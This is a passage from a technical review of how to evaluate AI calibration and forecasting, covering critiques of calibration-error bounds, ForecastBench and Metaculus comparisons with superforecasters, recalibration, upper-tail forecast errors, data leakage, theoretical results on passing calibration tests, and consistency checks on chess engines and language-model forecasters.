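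This estimate also depends on L, and nobody has measured L for near-certain answers, where it matters most. In Wang's MMLU data, between 77% and 92% of each model's confidences were above 99%. Wang estimated L from twenty equal-width bins, so all of those answers fell into the same bin.

### Judging accuracy by a calibration floor

Wang also applies the floor to differences in accuracy, and dismisses 77% of comparisons between three models on the 57 subjects of MMLU as noise. But accuracy is much easier to measure than calibration, because it is a simple average and needs no bins.

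On high school macroeconomics, for example, one model answered 78% of 390 questions correctly and another answered 89%. Wang treats this difference as noise because it is below the calibration floor of 13.7 points. But Wang's own formula for accuracy, 2√(ε(1 − ε)/n), gives a floor of about 4 points, and an 11-point difference would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. When Wang applies the accuracy formula to 64 comparisons between well-known models, only 23% are doubtful. The same objection applies to Wang's claim that typical gains on seven of eleven major benchmarks are too small to verify, at least for benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, which counts how many software problems a model fixes.

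### Choosing which answers to label

A model's confidences are free to collect and only the labels cost money, so evaluators can look at the confidences first and choose which answers to check. According to Wang, this reduces the best possible error to about √(ε/m), which doesn't depend on L. For MMLU, the error would be 0.3 points instead of 2.2.

The gain comes from knowing the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy. *V-ECE* (2026) shows that estimating the average absolute gap amounts to learning whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each confidence level. Evaluators can then average the signed differences, so random errors cancel out. Wang's method uses half the labels to find the direction at evenly spaced confidence levels and the other half to measure the gap where the direction is clear.

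The proof wrongly assumes that a gradually changing gap between stated confidence and accuracy can stay near zero only over a short range of confidences. A perfectly calibrated model has a gap of zero at every confidence, so the gap's direction is never clear. The claimed gain is therefore unproven for nearly calibrated models, which are the ones that are hard to check.

Wang's experiment doesn't fill this gap. With 2,000 labels, the method estimated ECE to within about 0.9 points for three models on MMLU, but those models were overconfident by 12 to 26 points. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. For Llama 3.1 405B, this difference is 96% minus 84%, or 12 points, and the measured ECE was 11.8. Evaluators can estimate this difference from randomly chosen answers, with a standard error of about 0.3 points on MMLU, so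 the 2.2-point floor doesn't apply to models like these.

### Evaluation without labels

Labels become scarce when questions are too hard for people to answer, so it would help to measure calibration without them. Wang proves that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate this way. Suppose a model gives every answer 99% confidence. In one world it is right 99% of the time, and in another it is always wrong. A method without labels receives the same questions, answers and confidences in both worlds, so it must give the same estimate. The true gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0 and 99 points, so the estimate is off by at least 49.5 points in one world.

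The proof is correct, but only because it allows worlds in which nothing a judge can see, including confidence, is connected to the truth. It doesn't use a judge's knowledge that Paris is the capital of France, because it also covers a world in which Paris is not the capital. The proof also leaves out the error rate, which the rest of the paper takes as given. An evaluator who knows that the model is wrong 1% of the time can rule out the second world.

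The theorem therefore limits what can be guaranteed, but it does not support Wang's stronger claim that self-evaluation provides "zero information". In Wang's data, answers with higher confidence were right more often for all three models on MMLU. Wang objects that confidence didn't predict the size of the calibration gap, since the correlation was not statistically significant for most models and benchmarks. But some of these correlations rest on very few bins. One is −0.50 with a p-value of 0.67, which is what three bins would give.

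*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement among a model's repeated answers to the same question separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with twice the resolution on 842 questions. Agreement had a worse ECE, though, and measuring both resolution and ECE required labels.

A guarantee is possible when something connects the forecasts to the truth. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a weaker model is known to be calibrated. In its example, the weaker model gives every investment a 50% chance of doubling, while a stronger model gives half of them 10% and the other half 70%. Since the weaker model is calibrated, half the investments must double. The stronger model's forecasts average 40%, so they can't be calibrated. Raising them to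 20% and 80% improves the Brier score by 0.01, whichever half of the investments double.

Kong and colleagues prove that such a guaranteed improvement exists exactly when the two models' forecasts can't both be calibrated. In experiments on small language models, they used the version of each model from before fine-tuning as the reference, and reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by over 40% on common benchmarks. For forecasts of 99.9%, the reference would have to be reliable at that level, and somebody would need labels to establish that.

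### Checking only the most confident answers

Evaluators who care about near-certain answers can check calibration on those answers alone, rather than averaging over all answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) sorted models' answers into five levels of confidence and found that almost all the models were worst calibrated at the top two. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with a gap of 0.8 points between its confidence and its accuracy at the highest level. Even that gap would be too large for a model that states 99.9% confidence.

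Checking a claim of 99.9% also requires an unusually accurate answer key. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, language models wrote the key, and an independent model disagreed with it on 37 of 1,065 items. Leaving those items out changed the ECE by only half a point. But if a third of the disagreements were mistakes in the key, a perfect model would appear wrong more than 1% of the time.

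## AI forecasters compared with the best human forecasters

Forecasts of real events can't be scored until the outcomes are known, so researchers often compare AI forecasters with people who have strong records. The usual comparison group is the superforecasters, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues selected for their unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments. By late 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. There is much less evidence about the systems' near-certain forecasts.

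### ForecastBench and the parity finding

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the main benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions from prediction platforms, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record.

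Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and current AI systems answer different ones. To compare them, the institute adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. For a market question, the adjustment is simple:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the market price

A negative adjusted score means the forecaster did better than the market. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters' average Brier score on the 57 resolved market questions was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market, which gave the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.017. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well forecasters in general did on them.

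In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017 points over both kinds of question, and expected AI to catch up in November. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several language models.

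The institute tested whether each system's accuracy differed from that of the superforecasters. The p-value, the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two were equally accurate, was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either, because there may have been too few questions to detect a difference. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

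AI forecasters compare better with the best human forecasters on dataset questions. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that counts only these questions. Forecasters do well on them by looking up a lot of data and calculating base rates, which language models do quickly.

### Objections to the comparison

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that no human forecasts have been added to this comparison since 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also warns that its statistical method for linking the two sets of questions becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams, which made forecasters more accurate in earlier experiments. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters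 Actually Said About ForecastBench* also reports a concern that AI developers can make many attempts. The best of many entries was probably lucky as well as good, so its score will overstate its skill.

The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but apparently had not published results by early December. A new round would solve the problem of the old baseline, but not necessarily the others.

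Another objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. ForecastBench gives forecasters each market question's price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Superforecasters saw the prices too, and some referred to them in their explanations. The institute's own baseline models did little better without the prices than someone who always says 50%. Adding the prices improved their forecasts a lot, but submitting the prices unchanged would have been more accurate.

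Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price on the day forecasts were due. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. This is a harder standard than matching the price that forecasters saw, because the later price reflected ten more days of news. Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters deserve separate, uncorrected tests because other people had already singled them out, and both pass. That is fair for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start. But the institute had singled out Cassi for its high score on largely the same questions, so its result is weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.004 would normally be.

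Copying market prices matters especially for extreme probabilities. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. A system can therefore build a good record of near-certain forecasts by repeating those prices, and that record would be weak evidence of how reliable the system is where no market exists.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but one correct forecast isn't enough to show that 100% was a better estimate than the market's.

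### Metaculus's tournaments

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids using an old human baseline by having its ten professional forecasters, or pros, compete with AI systems on the same new questions. The AI systems can't see the pros' forecasts. Metaculus combines the pros' forecasts into one team forecast and those of the ten best AI systems into another. A negative score means that the AI team did worse than the pros.

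| Season | AI team's score against the pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | not significant (p = 0.94) |

Metaculus reports that in the spring the pros did better than the AI team on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but when the AI team won, it often won by more. Nine of the ten pros also beat every individual AI system. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four did by the summer. Adding more AI systems to the team did not help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

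In August 2026, AI systems also held five of the top ten places, including first, in a Metaculus tournament open to the public, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches, but has dropped the view, held a year earlier, that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

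Together with ForecastBench, these results make it likely that the best AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters, and perhaps ahead on questions that mostly require data. They don't yet show that AI is superhuman at forecasting in general.

### What an average score misses

If a system gives a 0.1% chance to events that really have a 1% chance, its Brier score worsens on average by 0.000081 per question. That is about 1/200 of the 0.017 gap that once separated AI systems from superforecasters. Even if the system made this tenfold error on every question, its leaderboard rank would hardly change.

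A rival who correctly said 1% would get a better average score, but it would take a long time to show. The difference between their scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about 0.0018, because everything depends on the few events that happen. For the rival's expected lead to be two standard errors, the number of questions n must satisfy

2 × 0.0018 / √n = 0.000081

so n is about 2,000. The superforecasters' adjusted market score rests on 57 questions of all kinds and has a margin of error of about 0.017 either way.

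Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which penalizes this error more. The error lowers the score by about 1.4 points per question, where a point is a hundredth of a unit of log score. That is more than the AI team's deficit in the spring, but the margin of error on that deficit was 3.6 points, and few of the questions would have had such extreme forecasts. Detecting the error by the same standard takes about 1,100 questions under the log score.

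Counting the events that happen despite near-zero forecasts is a quicker test than comparing scores. If an evaluator collects 300 independent forecasts of 0.1%, the chance that two or more of the events happen is 4% if the forecasts are right and 80% if the true rate is 1%. This test requires forecasts published separately by probability, which neither ForecastBench's nor Metaculus's headline comparison provides.

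### How often confident forecasts fail

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) reports results by forecast probability. It tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that resolved in October and November 2025. The models were given only the text and rules of each question, with no news or market price. When they were more than 90% confident in their answers, they were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time.

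Nel also reports calibration scores, but four of the five are unreliable. The instructions asked each model to answer yes or no and then give the probability of yes. GPT-5.2 answered no to 231 questions but gave a probability below 50% only once, so it was evidently stating its confidence in its own answer. Nel's calculation therefore treats "no, and I'm 95% sure" as a 95% forecast of yes. Three other models often did the same. Only Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have followed the instructions consistently:

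| Claude's forecast | Questions | Average forecast | Share of events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 36 | 5% | 19% |
| 10–30% | 74 | 21% | 27% |
| 30–50% | 67 | 40% | 34% |
| 50–70% | 63 | 60% | 52% |
| 70–90% | 40 | 79% | 60% |
| 90–100% | 20 | 95% | 70% |

Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) was 12 percentage points. Some of that is chance, since a perfectly calibrated model making the same forecasts would have had an ECE of about 6 points. But chance can't explain the errors at the two ends of the table. If Claude had been well calibrated, about three of its 56 most confident forecasts would have been wrong, but 13 were.

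Models do much better when they have news and prices. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 model versions with both on Prophet Arena, a live benchmark. The test covered 1,367 Kalshi events that resolved before 11 October 2025 and excluded forecasts made in the last three hours before resolution. GPT-5 had an ECE of 4.2 points and a Brier score of 0.184, compared with 6.9 points and 0.187 for the market's own prices. The best-calibrated model, OpenAI's o3, was almost always right when it gave a probability below 10% or above 90%.

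This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether a forecast of 99.9% can be trusted. Yang and colleagues grouped forecasts into ten equal bins, which are too wide to test that. About three quarters of the events were in sports, and the events contained 72,136 yes-or-no questions, an average of 53 each. Many of these were probably long shots, as in a championship with 30 teams, where at least 29 must lose. Low forecasts for most of the teams are then easy to get right, and the outcomes are far from independent.

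### Recalibrating and capping forecasts

Developers can correct overconfidence after the fact. In the usual method, Platt scaling, they fit two numbers, a and b, to past outcomes and then replace each forecast p with a new one, p′:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

If *b* is less than 1, forecasts move away from the extremes. Temperature scaling is the same method with *a* set to 0. Nel recommends applying one of these methods before using a model's probabilities to make decisions. But Cassi's developers told Bastani and colleagues that they don't recalibrate, because current models are already broadly well calibrated.

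Recalibrating Claude's KalshiBench forecasts means turning its average forecast of 95% into 70% and its average forecast of 5% into 19%, which requires b to be about 0.4 and a about −0.3. The same formula turns 99.9% into 92% and 0.1% into almost 5%. But this correction is based on 56 forecasts, nearly all of them less extreme than 99.9%. Using it at 99.9% assumes that the formula still holds that far out, much as extreme value theory assumes a shape for the tail. The right correction also depends on the conditions under which the model forecasts. A model that has news and prices may already be close to calibrated, in which case this correction would make its forecasts much worse.

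A simpler remedy is to cap forecasts, for example to between 1% and 99%. This protects an overconfident forecaster. Under the log score, a forecast of 1% does better on average than one of 0.1% whenever the event happens more than about 0.4% of the time. Under the Brier score, the threshold is 0.55%.

The cap also barely worsens Brier scores, so a developer trying to climb a leaderboard based on them has little reason to learn to tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. But someone deciding whether to allow a dangerous activity may care mostly about such differences, and a capped forecast is the same for a risk of one in a hundred as for a risk of one in a million.

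### More capable models with worse upper tails

A forecaster can also be wrong about how large an outcome might be. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found a kind of forecast that gets worse as models become more capable. They tested 29 models on quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly start to fall, such as infections in an epidemic.

Their first test used simulated games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which AI players build rival empires. Because the games were new, no model could have learned the outcomes in training. Each model read a report on the state of a game and forecast quantities such as an empire's treasury, territory and population. It gave five values for each quantity, including the 90th percentile, which it thought the outcome had a 10% chance of exceeding. The researchers scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability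 score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over all possible thresholds.

They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' forecasting scores and their general ability on other benchmarks. A positive correlation means that more capable models forecast better. The correlation was +0.67 at the shortest range and −0.42 at the longest. The drop came mainly from the upper end of the forecasts. The correlation for the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 to −0.57, while the one for the 10th percentile hardly changed. More capable models detected the growth and projected it further, so their errors were larger when it stopped.

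To find the cause, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics that grow exponentially until a public health measure reverses them. More capable models did worse on these, but better on series that grew in a straight line before a similar crash. The effect therefore needs both accelerating growth and a reversal. It also appeared in real data:

| Data | Rank correlation between ability and CRPS performance | 95% confidence interval |
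|---|---|---|
| Freeciv, longest range | −0.42 | −0.72 to −0.02 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
| Straight-line growth, then a crash | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
| Covid-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| US house prices after 2005 | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
| US measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 | +0.33 to +0.85 |
| US measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |

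The measles result is the most informative of those from real data. Merrill and colleagues chose the Covid, housing and inflation data because they knew that growth had ended, which favours forecasters who expect it to end. For measles, they used every season from 1928 to 1962 with adequate data, which gave 1,339 series. More capable models were better at anticipating the worst outbreaks but overshot in ordinary seasons, which were more common. An evaluator who looked only at the worst outbreaks would therefore prefer the models that did worse overall, another example of the forecaster's dilemma. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no such effect.

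Scoring the same forecasts at a single threshold can reverse the ranking. For the four Freeciv quantities that often fall, the correlation was −0.50 under CRPS but +0.50 when the researchers converted the forecasts into probabilities of passing one threshold and used the Brier score. For measles, the Brier score showed no clear relationship.

The penalty for a single percentile, known as pinball loss, explains how this can happen. If a forecaster names a value v as the 90th percentile and the outcome is y, the loss is

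0.9 × (y − v) if y is above v, and 0.1 × (v − y) if it is below

Suppose an empire's treasury holds 1,000 coins and later falls to 800. Two models gave a 30% chance that it would exceed 1,000, so they get the same Brier score on that question. But one model's 90th percentile was 5,000 coins and the other's was 500,000, so their pinball losses are 420 and 49,920.

ForecastBench and similar benchmarks would not show this difference because they score only yes-or-no questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Merrill and colleagues work, plans to add questions about percentiles to ForecastBench.

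Another experiment suggests that model size and training both contribute to the poor scores. The researchers compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. On the crashing epidemics, that training made the score at least ten times worse in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one.

How much this matters in practice is less clear, because most of the tests on real data gave models numbers without labels, and adding labels often helped. Naming the country and starting date of the Covid data raised the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. For measles, adding one sentence saying that the data described a communicable disease raised it from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks. But labels made no difference for hyperinflation, even though models recognized the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions about it. Claude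 Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation but still followed the trend, and its central forecast was about seven million times too high.

The statistical evidence is also mixed. The Freeciv and measles intervals only just exclude zero, and only one of the six Freeciv quantities had a significant negative correlation on its own. The main text gives a probability of 1 in 64 for the observed pattern of four negative and two positive correlations, but according to an appendix, the true probability is higher because the models' errors on different quantities are related. The simulated epidemics and the straight-line control are much stronger evidence.

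The models gave no percentile more extreme than the 90th, so the study doesn't test forecasts of 0.1%. It does show that a model can be the best at predicting whether a threshold will be passed but among the worst at predicting by how much.

### What one surprise proves

A forecast made in mid-2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, by the end of the year. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the one about the equations of fluid flow.

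This doesn't prove that 5% was wrong. If a calibrated forecaster gives 5% to each of 20 independent events, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them happens. People also remember this forecast because it failed, so a fair test would include the same forecaster's other 5% forecasts.

But the surprise is still evidence. It is ten times as likely if the true chance was 50% as it is if the true chance was 5%. Suppose an observer had thought there was a 10% chance that the forecaster was badly out of touch, so that events given 5% really had a 50% chance. The observer should now raise that 10% to

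(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 53%

If the forecast had been 0.1% instead of 5%, the result would be 98%. A single failure can therefore be strong evidence against a claim of near-certainty, even though a single success is almost no evidence for it.

The observer should also ask which other forecasts rest on the same mistake. A forecaster who underestimated AI's mathematical ability in one forecast has probably done so in others. If several of those also fail, the failures are weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures, but they show that the forecaster's other predictions about AI progress need correcting.

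### Tests on past questions

Checking extreme probabilities takes hundreds or thousands of outcomes, so evaluators are tempted to use questions that have already resolved. This risks leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the model. Its training data may cover the event, or, if it can search the web, it may find a page written or updated afterwards.

Leakage makes confident forecasts look especially accurate. Suppose a model gives a probability of 99.9% to each of 400 past events. It has memorized the outcomes of 300 and gets those right, but it gets three of the other 100 wrong. Its measured error rate is 0.75%, but on new questions, where it has no memorized outcomes, it would be wrong 3% of the time.

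Models can also recall events incorrectly. Yang and colleagues asked them about 100 events that happened before their training data ended. GPT-5 was right about every economic and political event it claimed to recall. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to recall events in every category, but were wrong about nearly all of the political and weather events they claimed to recall.

Nel reduced the risk of leakage by using only questions that resolved after the models' stated training cutoffs. Prophet Arena, Metaculus and ForecastBench go further by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. Simulated worlds such as the Freeciv games produce new outcomes immediately, which avoids leakage without a wait for real events. However, good calibration in a game may not carry over to the real world.

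Even live forecasts can mislead if evaluators score them too soon. If 1,000 questions each ask whether an event will happen by 2030, and each event has a true chance of 1%, the only questions resolved after a year will be those where the event has already happened. A forecaster who correctly said 1% for all 1,000 would appear wrong on every resolved question. Of the 90 market questions that the superforecasters answered in July 2024, 33 had not resolved two years later. Evaluators can avoid this bias by scoring whole batches of questions only after every deadline in them has passed.

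### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still pass a calibration test in the long run, whatever the weather does. This is true even when there is no leakage and outcomes are plentiful and arrive promptly.

No fixed forecasting rule can guarantee this. An opponent who knows the rule and controls the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast would be too low or too high. The forecaster can avoid this by choosing each forecast at random, so that the opponent knows the odds of each possible forecast but not which one will come up.

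A later, simpler version of the proof shows how to choose. The forecaster uses only round numbers (0%, 10%, 20% and so on) and keeps a running total for each, adding y − p every time it forecasts p, where y is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. A positive total means it has rained more often than forecast on those days. The total for 0% can never be negative and the total for 100% can never be positive, so there must be two neighbouring numbers where the lower one's total is zero or more and the higher one's is zero or less.

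If either number's total is zero, the forecaster states that number. Otherwise it picks between the two at random, each with probability proportional to the size of the other's total. If the total is +2 for 30% and −3 for 40%, it says 30% with probability three fifths and 40% with probability two fifths. Rain would make the error at 30% worse and the error at 40% better, and a dry day would do the opposite. With these probabilities, the two effects almost cancel on average, whether or not it rains. Over many days the totals stay small compared with the number of forecasts, so the forecaster ends up nearly calibrated. Spacing the numbers more closely can make the remaining error as small as desired.

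Alvaro Sandroni showed in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003) that the problem goes beyond calibration. If a test looks at one forecaster's finite record and almost always passes someone who knows the true probabilities, then an ignorant forecaster who randomizes in the right way can almost always pass it too. Lance Fortnow and Vohra partly solved this problem in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2009) by constructing a test that an ignorant forecaster can reliably pass only by solving very hard computational problems.

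The trick needs constant feedback, so it would not work for forecasts about events decades away. But it matters even if nobody is cheating, because a developer who trains a system only to be calibrated rewards it for matching past frequencies, whether or not it learns anything about what causes the events.

Proper scores offer a better defence because they also reward forecasters for distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. But we can recognise a bad score only by comparing it with a better one. In Dawid's rainy town, the uninformed forecaster's Brier score of 0.25 would be the best possible if the rain were truly unpredictable.

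Other researchers therefore test forecasters against each other. In *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein considered two forecasters, one of whom knows the true probabilities, and picked the one who had given the higher probability to what happened. They proved that this test will very probably pick the informed forecaster unless the other's forecasts are close to the true probabilities most of the time. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, published the same year, Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart checked calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. For example, if they look only at days when one forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain and the other gives 90%, at most one of the two can be well calibrated on those days.

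Comparative tests work only if at least one of the forecasters is well informed. If two AI systems both give a 0.1% chance to events that happen 1% of the time, comparing them won't reveal the error. If a superhuman system can be compared only with weaker forecasters, beating them doesn't show that its 0.1% forecasts are accurate.

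## Chess engines and forecasters checked for contradictions

When no rival is good enough for a comparison, evaluators can still check a system's answers against each other. Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. At least one of these numbers is wrong, because no team can win without getting through the group stage. Evaluators can see this without football expertise and before the result is known.

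Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put the idea in general form. Let f(x) be a system's answer to question x. A consistency check pairs a relation P between questions with a relation Q between answers, chosen so that if P holds for the questions, Q must hold for the true answers. The system is consistent if, for all questions,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

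In the example, P is "the first event can't happen without the second" and Q is "the first probability is no higher than the second". People only need to verify P and Q, so the check works even on a system that answers the questions better than any judge.

A single violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, though not which one. It also sets a minimum size for the error. If a forecaster gives 30% and 50% to two wordings of the same question, one of those forecasts is off by at least 10 percentage points, whatever the true probability is.

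### Contradictions in a superhuman chess engine

Fluri and colleagues checked for contradictions in Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. Leela scores each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). People can see whether Leela wins its games, but they usually can't tell whether its score for a particular position is right.

They can, however, recognize positions that should have the same score. If a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who is winning. Rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Swapping the two sides' positions and whose turn it is also makes no difference. Leela's score should hardly change after the move it recommends, because the score is meant to reflect best play by both sides.

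The researchers tested the symmetries on 200,000 randomly generated positions without pawns, and the other rules on 400,000 positions from master-level games. The table shows how often two scores that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Rule | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetries | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
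| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Mirrored positions | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

A gap of 0.5 is the difference between a certain draw and a 50% chance of winning with a 50% chance of drawing. Recommended moves produced gaps that large in roughly 120 of the 400,000 positions. In one of the worst cases, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move that let White go for checkmate. After that move, Leela's estimate of Black's chances fell to zero.

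Leela did best on mirrored positions, probably because its network receives each board from the viewpoint of the player to move, which makes a position and its mirror image almost the same input. If Leela misjudges one, it will misjudge the other in the same way and pass the check.

Leela evaluates a position by searching through possible continuations. Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 steps to 3,200, reduced violations of the recommended-move rule by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the violation. If that trend continued, reducing them a hundredfold would take 160 to 6,000 times as much search.

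The researchers also ran a targeted search for contradictions. They started with random boards, kept the ones with the largest discrepancies, swapped pieces between them, made small changes and repeated the process. A discrepancy over 0.5 appeared in 0.05% of random boards and in 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.3% of positions in three runs of the targeted search. Fluri and colleagues report up to nine times as many failures, but that figure compares very rare failures, of which the random search found only about five. Targeted searches are good for finding out whether serious errors exist, but they can't show how often errors occur in ordinary use, because they select the positions where errors are most likely.

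Stockfish, another superhuman engine, also violated all four rules. But Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, repeated an earlier study of Stockfish and concluded that such tests are "not yet an effective technique" for finding its faults. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that they reproduced the earlier contradictions with a shallow search, but found Stockfish much more consistent when it searched deeper. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a fault. A programmer may not mind if two quick approximations differ, but someone who relies on one of them needs to know that it could be far off.

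### Betting against a forecaster

Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which were OpenAI's main models in 2023 but are now long obsolete. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 11% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Measuring contradictions in percentage points understates how large they are near certainty. A forecaster who gives an event 50% and its opposite 60% is 10 points out, and so is one who gives 89% and 1%. But the second forecaster's 89% implies odds of about 8 to 1 for the event, while the 1% implies 99 to 1.

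*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much money a trader could make from the contradiction. Each forecast can be treated as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. If a forecaster gives 70% to one wording of a question and 40% to another, a trader can buy a ticket at 40 cents, sell one at 70 cents and keep 30 cents whatever happens.

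With fixed prices, the trader could repeat this forever. Paleka and colleagues therefore assume that prices move as the trader bets. A trader who moves a price from p₀ to p earns ln p − ln p₀ if the event happens and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − p₀) if it doesn't. In the example, the trader moves both prices to the same p and earns

2 ln p − ln 0.7 − ln 0.4 if the event happens, and
2 ln(1 − p) − ln 0.3 − ln 0.6 if it doesn't

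These amounts are equal when p is 55.5%, and the trader then makes 0.095 either way. The trader's forecasts beat the original ones by exactly this much under the log score. For any two forecasts p and q of the same event, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least 0.01, which is about what a trader would make from forecasts of 50% and 60%.

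### Do contradictions reveal inaccuracy?

To test whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, Paleka and colleagues took 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All the events came after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o turned these into sets of related questions, such as whether A will happen, whether B will happen if A does, and whether both will happen. Each forecaster answered every question separately. The table shows the correlation between the trader's average profit and the forecasters' Brier scores. A positive number means forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate.

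| Check | Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | P(A and B) is possible given P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
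| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of its chances with and without B, weighted by P(B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | P(A or B) is possible given P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

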